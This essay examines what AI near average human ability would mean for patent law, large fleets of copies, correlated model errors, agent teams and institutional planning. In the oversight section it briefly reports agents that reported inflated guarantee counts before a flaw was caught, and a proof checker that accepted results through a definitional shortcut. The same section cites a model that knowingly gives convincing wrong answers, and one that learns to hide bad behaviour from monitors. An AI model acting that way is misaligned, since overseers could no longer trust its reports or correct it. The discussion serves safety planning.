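The legal scholar Ryan Abbott argues that once machines are safer than people at a task, courts should judge people's conduct against the machine's. Average-level AI would seldom be safer than people in skilled work, but it might be in routine tasks where people make mistakes because they are tired or bored.

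### The person of ordinary skill

An inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a "person having ordinary skill in the art", an imagined ordinary practitioner in the field. *The Ghost in the Patent System* (Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen, 2022) compares this figure to the reasonable person and notes that courts also use it to decide whether a patent describes the invention in enough detail. To judge obviousness in the United States, an examiner identifies what people already knew, how the invention differs from it and what level of skill was ordinary in the field (Manatt, *U.S. Patent Office Updates Guidance on Obviousness but Sidesteps Use of AI*). The examiner then asks whether someone with that skill would have found the difference obvious.

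In patent law, the "skilled person" represents an average researcher, according to *Everything Is Obvious* (Abbott, 2020). The law traditionally treats this person as competent but not inventive. In an article with the same title, Abbott argues that once researchers routinely use inventive machines, the law should assume that the skilled person does too. More inventions would then count as obvious, and fewer would qualify for a patent. If a machine could easily have found a new drug, the public would gain little by granting someone a monopoly on it.

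Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, sees AI as a threat to the whole patent system, because a skilled person with sufficiently good AI might find every invention obvious. Companies could then lose their reward for work that is still expensive after the idea is found, such as clinical trials. AIPPI, an international association for intellectual property, has discussed a more limited standard, under which the skilled person is human and uses AI only if the average person in the field would be expected to. This standard could rise gradually, at different speeds in different industries.

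The US Patent and Trademark Office has not adopted Abbott's proposal. Messinger reports in *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool* that the office requires its own AI tools to apply the conventional standard, without assuming that the skilled person has a wide-ranging AI tool. Officials said they were still watching for relevant court decisions. The office's guidance on obviousness doesn't address AI, according to Manatt.

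The USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (November 2025) says that only natural persons can be inventors and treats AI as a tool. But IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) points out that this guidance doesn't bind the courts. The Federal Circuit, the main American appeal court for patents, has not yet settled how much of the thinking a person must do when AI carries out most of the analysis.

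A ceiling near the human average would make the dispute much less serious. Ordinary skill in chemistry is already far above the median adult's, so one copy of an average-level AI would add little insight to a chemist's work. It would mostly widen searches, for example by looking through patents in distant fields for a valve that might suit a bakery oven. The law already assumes that the skilled person knows the relevant publications in the field, so wider searches would matter mainly when the idea came from another field. Patents would come under more pressure if thousands of cheap copies could try different combinations until one worked.

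## What many average-level copies could do together

One average-level AI would draft contracts poorly, but a law firm could run 10,000 copies of it, and the limits of each copy need not limit what they achieve together. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues think AI collectives are unlikely to plateau near human level, even if individual systems do. But extra copies can make up for limited ability only in some kinds of work, and they help least when they all make the same mistakes.

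### What copies have that employees don't

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital machines that grow with computing power, including speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At ten times human speed, a copy that ran day and night would do 42 forty-hour weeks of work in a single week. Amodei is describing AI far more capable than the average person, though, and he notes that slow software or physical processes may limit its speed. Working faster also doesn't help a copy with tasks it couldn't do in any amount of time.

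A machine can also hold much more in working memory than a person can. An average-level copy could compare a contract with every page of a thick file of leases without missing a clause, although it might not recognise which clause mattered.

An AI system can be copied exactly, including whatever it has learned on the job. Suppose a bakery chain spends £1 million teaching one copy how it handles its leases. If the chain then runs 10,000 copies, the training works out at £100 per copy, whereas it would have to train human employees one by one. Copies can also pool their experience. If each of the 10,000 deals with one unusual lease a day, all of them could learn from 10,000 cases by the evening. A person who saw one such lease every working day would need about 40 years to see as many. Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of somebody else's decisions is not always enough to learn how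 to make good ones.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company built on these advantages. Copies of one chief executive could review every product and answer every customer, and the company could duplicate any team that had worked well. Patel is only 25 per cent sure that such firms would work roughly as he describes. Much of his case depends on copying outstanding people, such as Google's best engineers, and a ceiling near the human average would rule that out. Average-level copies would still communicate quickly and follow a single consistent policy.

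### How fast the number of copies could grow

Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) that the AI "population" could grow about 25-fold a year. The cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold, which together give the 25-fold figure. Genewein and colleagues' own, more cautious figures imply roughly tenfold growth. If investment in new hardware stopped growing, the number of copies would still rise about fourfold a year.

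| Yearly growth | Copies after three years, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 4-fold | 64,000 |
| 10-fold | 1 million |
| 25-fold | About 16 million |

All three rates assume that developers use the extra computing power to run more copies instead of larger models. That makes sense in a plateau, since larger models would be no more capable. But a plateau might also discourage investors, so the lowest rate may be the most realistic.

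Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, estimates in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that when a developer first builds a human-level system, the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over 1,000 times the number of people Google employs. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how much more computing power it takes to train such a system than to run it.

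In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky argues that copying people cheaply would by itself speed up economic growth. For most of history, larger populations had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the extra output fed more people. This loop broke when richer families started having fewer children, and a machine that copied adults would restore it. But many of his examples are exceptional people, such as the Nobel Prize-winning biologist Jennifer Doudna, and a population of median adults would have fewer valuable ideas per person.

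Ideas also get harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. The number of AI workers could grow 18-fold in 15 months at a rate of tenfold a year, but this would help only if they could do the research.

### When another opinion adds almost nothing

Suppose eleven judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least six are right is

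Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 75%

If 101 judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their errors independently, their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Eleven identical judges always vote the same way, so their majority is right only 60 per cent of the time.

Independence makes a majority vote less accurate when each judge is usually wrong. If each judge is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority vote of eleven judges is right only 25 per cent of the time. A large panel of independent average-level judges would therefore do worse than a single member on a technical question with a popular wrong answer.

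Most panels fall between complete independence and complete agreement. Suppose *N* judges each estimate a quantity, such as the damages a company should pay. Each estimate has variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. The sum of the estimates has variance *N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ², because every pair of judges contributes a shared part. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

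σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

If *N* judges give estimates that each have variance σ², and every pair of estimates has a positive correlation ρ, the average has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*N*. Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. An average of *m* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*, so the panel is equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent judges, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ.

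| Correlation (ρ) | Worth of 10 judges | Worth of 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a million copies together are no more accurate than two independent judges. The formula also leaves out any error that is the same on every question. If every judge sets damages 20 per cent too high, their average will also be 20 per cent too high.

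### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers. The task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72 per cent of the time, while independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. The best single model scored 71.8 per cent, so adding the other eight barely improved accuracy.

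The correct answer in this test was whatever most of 100 people chose, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements. But Kohli found the same pattern on a separate test with fixed correct answers, where the nine models were worth 2.0 votes. On the sentence tests, panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, according to an estimate that treats people as interchangeable.

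Simple remedies such as rewording the question or raising the temperature barely changed the result, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. More sophisticated ways of pooling the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, enlarged the panel to 32 models and still got only about two effective votes. But in panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker ones that made different mistakes improved a measure of the panel's diversity by 25 to 56 per cent and slightly raised its accuracy.

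Stronger models seem to share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of the overlap may arise because certain wrong answers are nearly right. Average-level models from different developers might therefore share fewer errors than today's best models do, but a firm that ran thousands of copies of one model wouldn't benefit from this difference.

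*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of people in earlier research. The 0.77 figure probably overstates how much the models' reasoning overlaps. When an unlikely event happens, every forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so even two perfect forecasters would have strongly correlated errors. The human figures also come from different questions.

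Sharing experience is one of the main advantages of copies, but it could make this problem worse. Copies that learn the same lessons will agree more, whether or not the lessons are right.

### Juries, referees, lenders and employers

Several institutions ask more than one person to decide because each may notice what the others miss. Suppose each of twelve jurors has a one-in-five chance of wrongly thinking an innocent defendant guilty. If their errors were independent, all twelve would be wrong in about one in 240 million such trials, whereas twelve identical copies would all be wrong in one in five. Human jurors aren't independent either, since they hear the same evidence and persuade one another, but unanimity among machines is especially easy to overrate. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, while independent models would have been wrong about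 0.02 per cent of the time.

In peer review, if each of three independent referees has a 30 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw, all three miss it 2.7 per cent of the time. Three copies of one model would miss the same flaws, so the figure would be 30 per cent. But using the same model at every journal would stop authors from getting a weak paper accepted by submitting it repeatedly. If each of five journals has an independent 20 per cent chance of accepting the paper by mistake, at least one will accept it 67 per cent of the time. If all five used the same reviewer, the chance would stay at 20 per cent. However, if the shared model misjudged a good paper, every journal would reject it.

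Shared errors in lending can turn separate losses into a crisis. Suppose each of ten banks has a 5 per cent chance of badly underestimating its borrowers' risk. If the banks judge independently, at least five make this mistake together about once in 16,000 cases. If they all use the same model, all ten make it once in 20 cases. The average number of banks making the mistake is the same, but a financial system can absorb one failure much more easily than ten.

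When many decision-makers use the same model, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated it in hiring, using 20 language models and real CVs and job descriptions. The firms were all filling the same kind of job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different models, about 20 per cent got none. With one shared model it would be 75 per cent, because every firm would invite the same people. Some of those left out may have been unsuitable for the job.

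In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person, and monoculture looked better for applicants. Those who got jobs tended to get ones they preferred, since the top candidates had several offers to choose from. People with time to send many applications also had less of an advantage. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job when firms shared a model, but about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Employers did worst with a single shared model and best with the latest models from several companies, whose greater accuracy outweighed their shared errors.

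Adding people to a panel of AI copies helps most if each copy gets less weight than each person. Eleven copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2 independent judges. Adding one equally accurate person whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises this to only 1.4 if all twelve opinions count equally, but to 2.2 if the person's opinion gets 45 per cent of the weight.

### What teams of agents gain and lose

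Workers in a team can also divide a job instead of all judging the same question. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single AI agents with teams in 260 set-ups, giving both the same tools and total computing budget.

| Task | Change in score compared with a single agent | Type of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | One agent coordinates the others |
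| Searching the web | +9% | Agents talk to each other directly |
| Planning in a game | −39% to −70% | All types |

These are relative changes, so if a single agent scored 30 points, a team that did 81 per cent better would score about 54. Financial analysis suits a team because different agents can examine revenue, costs and market conditions. In the planning game, each step depends on the last, so splitting the work left no agent with the whole plan.

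Teams generally did worse than a single agent on tasks where the agent already scored above 45 per cent. They also amplified errors, by the researchers' measure 17-fold when members worked separately and about fourfold when a coordinator checked the work. Kim, Gu and colleagues built a statistical model from these results. It explained only 37 per cent of the variation in scores, but it picked the best type of team for 87 per cent of the set-ups they had held back to test it.

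Because the budgets were equal, each member of a team had less computing power than an agent working alone, so the study probably understates what teams of average-level AI could do when extra copies cost almost nothing. Even with cheap copies, coordination gets harder as teams grow. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to exchange information, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. A coordinator reduces the number of links but must then read everyone's reports. Genewein and colleagues think an AI manager could communicate directly with every worker, so an AI organization would need fewer layers of management than a human company. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of software teams, notes that researchers attribute the limits of larger agent teams to repeated work and lack of diversity as well as to the burden of coordination.

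The largest teams have done best where software could check the result. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how an Anthropic model used about 60 subordinate agents in August 2026 to prove that more than 66 per cent of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie on the critical line. The hypothesis is that all of them do, and the previous record was about 42 per cent. In September, some 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the blow-up proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, a total of 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. Both teams used very strong models, so the results show that adding agents can help a capable model, but not that it can make up for a lack of ability.

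Without an automatic check, reviewing becomes the bottleneck. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave teams of agents broad research topics in optimisation and physical science, without suggesting any ideas of their own. Within weeks the agents had produced more than the two researchers could review in months, though the researchers found no major scientific errors in the part they had checked. Much less of the output from average-level copies would be worth reading. If 10,000 copies each wrote one report a day and 1 per cent were valuable, someone reading 20 reports a day would need 500 days to find the 100 good ones from a single day.

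### Where numbers can replace ability

Using many copies helps most in searches where success is easy to check, because more copies can make more attempts. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly produce at least one success, but if the chance is one in a billion, they will almost certainly all fail.

| Kind of work | What more average-level copies add |
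|---|---|
| Separate simple tasks, such as finding the cancellation clause in 10,000 leases | Output grows almost in proportion |
| Searching for something that software can test, such as a bug in a program | A great deal, if each copy has a realistic chance |
| Estimating or judging the same case | Little after the first few, unless their errors differ |
| A long plan in which each step depends on the last | Little, and sometimes a worse result |
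| A step that needs expert insight | Almost nothing, unless someone can break it into easier steps |

In chess, pooling many players' choices can remove slips without supplying insight. Voting helped models trained on weak players' games reach a rating of about 1500. But in 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat "the world". MacAskill and Moorhouse recount that tens of thousands of people analysed the game and voted on each move against him, with suggestions from four world-class players.

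Genewein and colleagues attribute the success of human organisations to parallel work and to diversity through specialisation. An aircraft company employs engineers who have spent years becoming much better than the median adult at one thing, which average-level copies by definition can't do. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question whether a large group of near-identical language models can gain anything comparable from teamwork.

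The copies could still do expert-level work if someone broke it into steps that an average person can follow. A solicitor might write 200 simple questions whose answers together show whether a lease is safe to take over, and the copies could answer them for the lease of every bakery in the country. The solicitor would be needed again only for leases with problems that the questions didn't cover.

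## How institutions can plan without knowing where ability stops

The solicitor can use 200 questions about leases to catch the copies' mistakes because the solicitor knows more than the copies. That will remain true if AI stays near the human average, but if AI comes to know more than the solicitor, the firm will need another way to catch mistakes. Years before anyone can be sure which will happen, the firm has to hire trainees, buy insurance and decide who signs contracts.

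### Who can check the work

Supervising an average-level AI would be much like supervising a trainee. A solicitor can read its draft, notice that it leaves out the landlord's right to cancel the lease, and fix the mistake. Existing liability and professional rules mostly fit this arrangement, because they already hold solicitors responsible for work that juniors prepare. Regulators would mainly need to make sure a qualified person actually reads the drafts.

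Expert review would then remain the final safeguard, but an imperfect one. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which scientific reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had planted in a manuscript. Training the reviewers helped little. Many copies of an AI system could also produce more work than reviewers can check.

If AI surpasses human experts, giving them more time to check its work may not help. Gusev and Bernal Neira say that a responsible person who can't check a claim provides "a signature rather than a safeguard". Mathematicians met a similar limit before modern AI, when referees spent years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and couldn't certify it. A computer later checked the proof step by step.

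The law would also fit less well, because a solicitor who misses a flaw that no competent solicitor could have found has arguably taken reasonable care. The client might then get compensation only if the law made the firm or the AI's developer liable without proof of carelessness.

Google DeepMind's safety plan assumes that human ability is not a ceiling for AI. Shah and colleagues reason that supervision gets harder as a system's lead over its supervisor grows, especially when the system works at machine speed and scale. For sufficiently powerful systems, they therefore plan to use AI to help with oversight instead of relying on people alone.

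AI help with reviewing work is most useful when confirming a mistake is easier than finding it. Suppose an AI drafts a 300-page agreement. A solicitor could spend a week reading it and still miss that clause 212 cancels a protection in clause 14. If a second AI points out the conflict, the solicitor can compare the two clauses in ten minutes and decide whether the second AI is right.

Computer-checked proofs involve a similar division of work. Software checks the steps, while a person or another AI checks that the formal statement means what it should. Skipping the second check is risky. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a group of AI agents whose proof checker accepted 34 of 71 results because of a shortcut in a definition.

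They also describe AI reviewers catching a fault in their own project. Their agents had built software to calculate guaranteed limits on the answers to optimisation problems, and reported guarantees for 269 of 289 test cases. Agents later reviewed the software and found that it was accepting steps it should have rejected. Only 188 of the original guarantees survived a recheck, and a new run produced 203. No person had spotted the problem, but the agents found it only after they had reported the inflated total.

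An AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI it reviews. The panel of nine models, for example, was worth only two independent votes. Shah and colleagues also consider a model that knowingly gives wrong answers convincing enough to pass human review. As a second line of defence, they would treat the AI like an untrusted employee, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. They warn against using the monitor's verdicts to train the model, because it might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

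### Four measures and two outcomes

An institution can avoid betting on one forecast by looking for measures that help in both cases.

| Measure | If AI stops near the average | If AI passes experts | Cost of changing course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping up expert training | Experts do the work AI can't | Experts audit AI and decide how to use it | Low, since the institution can train fewer people later |
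| Paying for human review | Remains the final safeguard | Misses more and more unless reviewers have AI help | Low |
| Delegating final decisions to AI | Worse decisions than experts would make | Possibly better decisions, but fewer people who can notice when they are wrong | High once people lose the skill |
| Rules triggered by measured capability | Mostly stay inactive | Take effect as ability rises, if the tests are good | Low, if the rules can also switch off |

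Expert training and triggered rules are useful whether AI plateaus or passes experts. The argument for training is strongest if AI plateaus, because experts would still do all the hardest work. If AI passes them, they would serve more as insurance. Gusev and Bernal Neira think each field will need people who can notice an error that several models share and judge whether a correct result is safe to release. They cite a drug-discovery model that proposed tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours after people redirected it to look for poisons. Checking its chemistry would not have made those results safe. But they admit that AI may eventually take over auditing too, and that they can't yet say what the extra experts would do.

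Human review is worthwhile whether AI plateaus near average human ability or passes experts, but its form may differ. If AI passes experts, reading everything it produces becomes a poor use of reviewers' time. Some software teams already have a person review only the changes they consider risky and leave the rest to automatic tests and AI reviewers.

Delegating final decisions to AI is the hardest measure to reverse. A hospital can switch off an AI in a day, but it may need ten years to train a surgeon. Cutting expert training causes the same problem, even if people still make every decision. A hospital that wants to try delegation can limit the damage by starting with one kind of decision and keeping enough staff in practice to resume making it themselves.

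### Rules that depend on a measurement

A triggered rule commits an institution in advance to act when AI reaches a stated level of ability. Google DeepMind uses such rules to guard against misuse. Shah and colleagues describe setting a threshold where a model becomes able to help someone cause severe harm, linking it to scores on particular tests, and scheduling work on protections by when they expect a model to reach it. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose similar commitments for research. A field would stop requiring a human reader for one kind of result once audits showed that AI reviewers judged it as well as experts, and would restore the requirement if a later audit showed otherwise.

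The audits have to be large enough to detect rare mistakes. If AI reviewers are wrong in a share *e* of their verdicts, the chance that a random sample of *n* verdicts contains no mistakes is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of verdicts are wrong, a sample of 59 has less than a 5 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. So 59 correct verdicts in a row are good evidence that the true error rate is below 5 per cent. Equally good evidence that it is below 1 per cent requires 299 correct verdicts in a row.

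These figures hold only if the auditors recognise every mistake. If they notice only 30 per cent, an error rate of 5 per cent looks like 1.5 per cent, and they need 199 apparently correct verdicts for the same confidence. Auditors can plant errors to estimate what share they miss, but planted errors may be easier to find than the mistakes of an AI with more expertise than they have.

Deciding when to start preparing is also difficult. If an institution takes 18 months to put new rules into practice, METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies a 32-fold increase in the length of software tasks AI can complete over that period. At that rate, an institution that wants protections ready for AI that can complete 1,600-hour projects would have to start work when AI can complete 50-hour ones. Starting that early raises the chance that the protections will never be needed, since AI could stop improving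 at 60-hour projects, but starting later risks not having them ready in time.

Shah and colleagues assume that ability will rise without large jumps as developers add computing power and research effort. If a new model could jump from well below a threshold to far above it, the institution would get no warning. The tests must also cover the work that a rule governs. AI's abilities are uneven, so success at mathematics shouldn't trigger a rule about legal advice.

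### Whether preparing costs nothing

Gusev and Bernal Neira claim that an institution that prepares for further progress and then meets a plateau "has lost nothing", because today's models already make it necessary to change how institutions check and publish research, give credit for it and train researchers. This reasoning holds for a plateau at the level of late-2026 models, in fields where those models already do much of the work, but not for a plateau near average human ability. In a field where AI never got beyond that level, many of the old arrangements would still have worked, and replacing them would have been a waste.

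Other parts of Gusev and Bernal Neira's argument also conflict with the claim. They accept that training more people uses money that could have bought computing power, and that waiting for someone to understand a result before using it slows work down. They also want each field to stop spending years perfecting skills that machines have made less valuable. If a field drops a skill and AI then turns out to be worse at it than experts were, the field will have too few people who can do that work. They note that the people now in training would bear the consequences of a wrong guess.

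In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

A weaker claim is easier to defend. Suppose preparation costs *C*, being unprepared costs *L* if AI passes experts, and the probability of that is *p*. Preparing is worthwhile on average when

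*pL* > *C*

If being unprepared would cost a university £20 million, spending £1 million on audits and trial rules makes sense if the chance of that loss is above 5 per cent, while a £12 million reorganisation makes sense only if it is above 60 per cent. An institution can therefore start with cheap steps it can reverse, and wait for better evidence before taking the expensive ones.

### Institutional change as the limit on speed

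The plans above treat AI's ability as the main unknown. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect ability to keep improving quickly, but think how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They object both to people who ignore the obstacles to such change and to people who want to preserve existing institutions unchanged.

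Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. If discovery takes four years and trials take eight, instant discovery would cut the total from twelve years to eight, and halving trial time as well would cut it to four. They therefore want researchers to ask how regulators could make testing faster and more efficient. They also want society to become better at withstanding harm from AI, which they consider the most neglected defence. Both kinds of work would be useful even if AI stopped improving.

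Large changes without institutional reform would count against the view that such changes depend on reform. For instance, AI-designed drugs might start reaching patients within three years under today's trial rules, or firms that hadn't reorganised might gain as much from AI as firms that had. Slow change is only weak support for the view, because it could also mean that AI isn't yet good enough at the work.

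Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. If agents start producing research papers that experts accept, that would be evidence against a growing gap. It would be much weaker evidence about the pace of social change, since even an AI that does brilliant research would have to wait for clinical trial results.

### Damage at any level of ability

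Law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that the design of current AI systems damages civic institutions such as courts, universities and the press, even when the systems work well. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine, which organisations such as hospitals put into practice.

They think AI harms expertise whether it is right or wrong. When it is right, people practise less and stop passing their knowledge on to colleagues. When it is wrong, someone has to fix the mistake or its effects spread. AI can also hide the rules behind a decision. If an insurer uses it to choose which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn only that care now costs more, not whether there was a good reason. People who turn to AI instead of each other also get less practice at handling disagreement. On this view, an institution shouldn't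 delegate important decisions to AI in either column of the table.

Part of their argument depends on how capable AI is. They say that AI "can only look backwards" and rarely produces original ideas. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 contradict this, at least in mathematics. The points about lost skills, hidden rules and isolation don't depend on that claim.

The best evidence against Hartzog and Silbey would come from comparing similar institutions that adopted AI at different times. Their claim that damage is inevitable would be hard to maintain if, after several years, staff at the courts that adopted AI first could still work unaided, explained their decisions at least as fully and had kept the public's trust.

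Judgments about how AI affects institutions depend on what it is compared with. In an abstract reproduced in *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, the law school dean Andrew Perlman objects that Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. Paul Horwitz, who reviews both papers for Jotwell, adds that trust in institutions and respect for their rules were declining before AI arrived. A fall in trust at courts that use AI would therefore be weak evidence that AI was responsible, unless trust fell less at courts that don't use it. But Horwitz also suggests that precaution may be wiser than ordinary cost-benefit analysis if the damage would be catastrophic and irreversible, which would be a reason not to wait for such evidence.

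### AI as a social technology

Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compare AI with markets and bureaucracies in *AI as Social Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay. All three help large numbers of people coordinate by simplifying a complicated world, and every simplification leaves something out. In nineteenth-century Chicago, standard grades let merchants buy grain without inspecting it. They also let grain elevator owners mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to sell it at a higher grade, at the farmers' expense.

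Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to bring similar losses and conflicts. Training a statistical model for good average performance means accepting worse performance in rare situations. An AI that summarises thousands of public comments may therefore report the common complaints but miss the one that describes a new problem. This is a reason to keep officials who know local conditions and can make exceptions. However, an AI could handle rare cases worse than common ones and still handle both better than the officials do.

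A government agency could test this argument by adding a few unusual but important comments to a large consultation. If AI found them as reliably as it found the common complaints, and more reliably than experienced officials did, that would be evidence against the argument.

Farrell and Shalizi also make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than either critics or supporters expect. For example, Chinese officials already manipulate economic statistics to look good to their superiors, and they could try to manipulate the documents an AI reads in the same way. The bet would look wrong if leaders could reliably use AI to get their orders carried out as intended and officials couldn't fool the AI.

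Their other main argument concerns trade-offs between goals that have no common measure. During the Second World War, the American War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. Better forecasts could have helped the board predict the consequences of each choice, but not decide how much civilian hardship was acceptable. No test score could show that an AI had got that decision right, because people who disagreed about the answer would also disagree about how to mark it.
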